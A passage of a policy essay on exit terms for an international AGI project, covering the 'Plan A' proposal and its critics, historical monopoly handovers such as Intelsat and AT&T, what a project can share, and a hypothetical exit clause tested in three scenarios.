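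The plan would leave companies free to compete in developing AI, but it still needs central control over chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. The planners think they could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

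Unlike the other proposals, Plan A says what happens by default if the deal collapses. The parties destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. Each side could also disable the other's computers if it were willing to lose its own, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has a procedure for destroying computers but none for settling disagreements before that point. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay also questions whether the threat of destroying the computers would keep the peace. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the sign that AI was getting out of control might be a panel of experts who disagree. One side might also destroy the computers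 for an unrelated reason, such as its economy depending on them less.

A defender of the plan conceded in reply that the deal has little structure and invited better ideas, but maintained that it would still be better than an unregulated race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that making both sides vulnerable does not necessarily make them safe. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and he objects to treating these countries as convenient locations without interests of their own.

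The planners see a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Alexander thinks such a deal must achieve its aims within a decade or two, because agreements between rivals tend to lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. In a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the planners' side gave the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly degrading by 2040.

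That estimate matters for any exit date because the agreement may end before the date arrives. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent, and a deal that began in 2029 would have roughly a 36 per cent chance of lasting until 2045, the latest date in Forethought's draft.

Plan A also ends in a transfer of control, but to AI systems rather than to other companies or governments. Once researchers were sure that these systems were safe, around 2040, governments would give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons, while people would continue to make everyday policy. This transfer would probably be harder to reverse than any other step in these proposals.

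### Five choices in an exit term

An exit term has to specify what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what the project hands over and to whom, what happens by default, and who can enforce it.

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for giving up control. Comsat stopped managing Intelsat on schedule in 1979, but the United States missed its target for handing over internet naming by sixteen years. An event can fit the reason for a monopoly more closely, as the end of the First World War did for Navy control of radio, but it is easier to dispute whether the event has happened. The Atomic Energy Commission went sixteen years without finding that any reactor type had "practical value", and OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI condition before anyone had used it.

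Forethought sensibly combines an event with a date, so that the date still applies if nobody recognizes the event. But its event probably comes too late. By the time AI can do almost every job more cheaply than people, it has presumably already taken over AI research, and five years later the project might not need anyone else. An earlier event, such as AI doing most of the project's own research, would start the countdown while the project's partners still had some influence.

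No party that gains from the decision should make it. OpenAI's board, for example, was to judge whether OpenAI had built AGI. Outside inspectors were useful in South Africa, but an outside body also has to be acceptable to both sides, and Baruch's United Nations commission was not.

Inspecting an AGI project looks at least partly feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, data centres would contain special monitoring hardware, and a separate centre, checked by all parties, would run tests without exposing private data. Such monitoring could show how the project used its chips, but people would still have to judge whether it was safe to let others compete.

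The default, meaning what happens if no one acts, has probably made the most difference in the earlier cases. It favoured release for the American rubber plants and the internet contract, but delay for Intelsat's interim terms. A default can also be so harsh that it becomes a bargaining tool, as happened with the deadline for renewing the Texas medical board. An AGI treaty that shut down every data centre if a deadline was missed would encourage the same tactic.

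Enforcement worked against AT&T, which a court could compel to comply, but only partly against Intelsat, because Congress relaxed a deadline it had set. Another weakness in Intelsat's case is that a private company holds the assets, although ITSO, the treaty organization that remained after the 2001 sale, still has 149 member states (ITSO, 2025).

Promises about an asset are hard to enforce once somebody else controls it. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) warns that the members have lost several orbital positions they once held in common. The members amended their treaty to protect such positions if the company gave them up, but four days before the amendment took effect, the government that had registered the position at 177 degrees east asked to cancel its registration.

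### What to hand over, and to whom

A project could share five different things, and could take some of them back much more easily than others.

| What the project shares | What others can then do | Can the project take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Spend the money | Yes, by stopping payments | Others stay dependent |
| Access | Use the models | Yes, by cutting users off | Misuse that the project fails to notice |
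| Votes | Approve or block decisions | Only by breaking its own rules | Slow decisions in an emergency |
| The right to compete | Train their own models | Only until rivals succeed | Careless developers and a new race |
| Model weights | Run and alter copies | No | Misuse that nobody can stop |

Profits and access are the safest things to share, but the project would stay in charge and decide what to build. Forethought would reserve 10 per cent of the equity, which could be worth a great deal of money, for countries that follow the rules. Half would be divided equally and half by population. Europe already had access to GPS when it decided to build Galileo, which shows that access alone may not be enough.

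Intelsat's 1973 terms ended the American voting majority, but the members with votes could still agree to keep everyone else out. The right to compete did more to end Intelsat's near-monopoly, and an AGI project could grant that right without giving away a dangerous model.

Model weights have no close precedent among the earlier cases. AT&T's rivals gained free use of inventions that its patents had already made public. Intelsat's members shared all their technical information. Forethought suggests that an AGI project could instead share only some of its technical information and distribute the weights in encrypted pieces.

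It also matters who receives the rights. Forethought proposes hiring companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the AI, and its draft would allow the rights to be transferred to a private company by a two-thirds vote. Unless the terms prevented it, the contractor would be the obvious buyer, as the operators of the American rubber plants were for those plants.

### One clause in three situations

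The clause below is a hypothetical one for a project like Forethought's, with made-up numbers.

1. The members' promise not to train large models outside the project ends on 1 January 2035, or eighteen months after AI comes to do most of the project's research, whichever is sooner.
2. Seven people decide whether AI does most of the research. The United States names three and the other founders name three, and the parties draw the chair by lot from a list agreed at the start. The panel has permanent access to the project's models and records. If three founders ask for a ruling and the panel gives none within sixty days, the condition counts as met.
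3. After the end date, any developer that follows the project's safety rules may train large models. The project keeps its own weights secret.
4. The promise ends without a vote. Five of the seven panel members may postpone this once, by six months, because of a specific danger. Any longer extension needs six of the nine founders and most countries outside the project.
5. From the first year, a tenth of the members' new AI chips go to independent laboratories. The project's own chips run only while six founders renew a licence each month, and supplier countries may stop deliveries if the project breaks the terms.

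**The project cooperates.** Three founders ask for a ruling on 1 January 2031, and on 1 March the panel finds that AI does most of the research. The promise ends on 1 September 2032. Independent laboratories can now train large models, though the project is probably well ahead of them. Real competition may take years to follow, as it did with reactors after 1954. The reserved chips are meant to shorten that wait by helping some potential competitors maintain their skills.

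**The project delays.** It withholds records and tells the panel to wait for better tests. The sixty days run out on 2 March 2031, so the condition counts as met and the promise will end on 2 September 2032. In August 2032 the project warns that other developers could soon build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Five panel members agree to postpone the end of the promise to 2 March 2033. Neither side's three members could have approved this with only the chair's support.

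A false warning delays release by six months. If the warning was true, six months may be too short, and the project would have to persuade most of the outside countries to accept a longer delay. The clause favors release, which is a real risk, but it opens competition under safety rules without publishing any weights. Under Forethought's draft, the project could have kept delaying indefinitely.

The founders might also all prefer to keep the monopoly, just as OpenAI and Microsoft both preferred to drop their AGI clause, so an extension here also needs the consent of countries outside the project.

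**The project refuses to end.** On the end date, the US government takes over the data centres on its territory and announces that the ban will continue. Four founders decline to renew the licence. If the hardware works as intended, the chips stop working within a month, and the United States has to bargain. If American engineers have found a way to bypass it, half of the project's computing power keeps running, and the other founders can only withhold new chips.

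Whether that is enough depends on how much the United States still needs those chips. If its AI is several years ahead and can help build replacements, the penalty will probably be too small, however well the clause is written. Congress could make refusal harder by putting the end date into American law beforehand, so that the government would need a new act to continue the ban, though Congress could still pass one.

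The partners would do better to find out early whether the project keeps its promises. They can use the reserved chips to test this in the first year, when the project still needs equipment from abroad. If it failed to deliver the promised tenth to independent laboratories, they could stop supplying it years before the end date.
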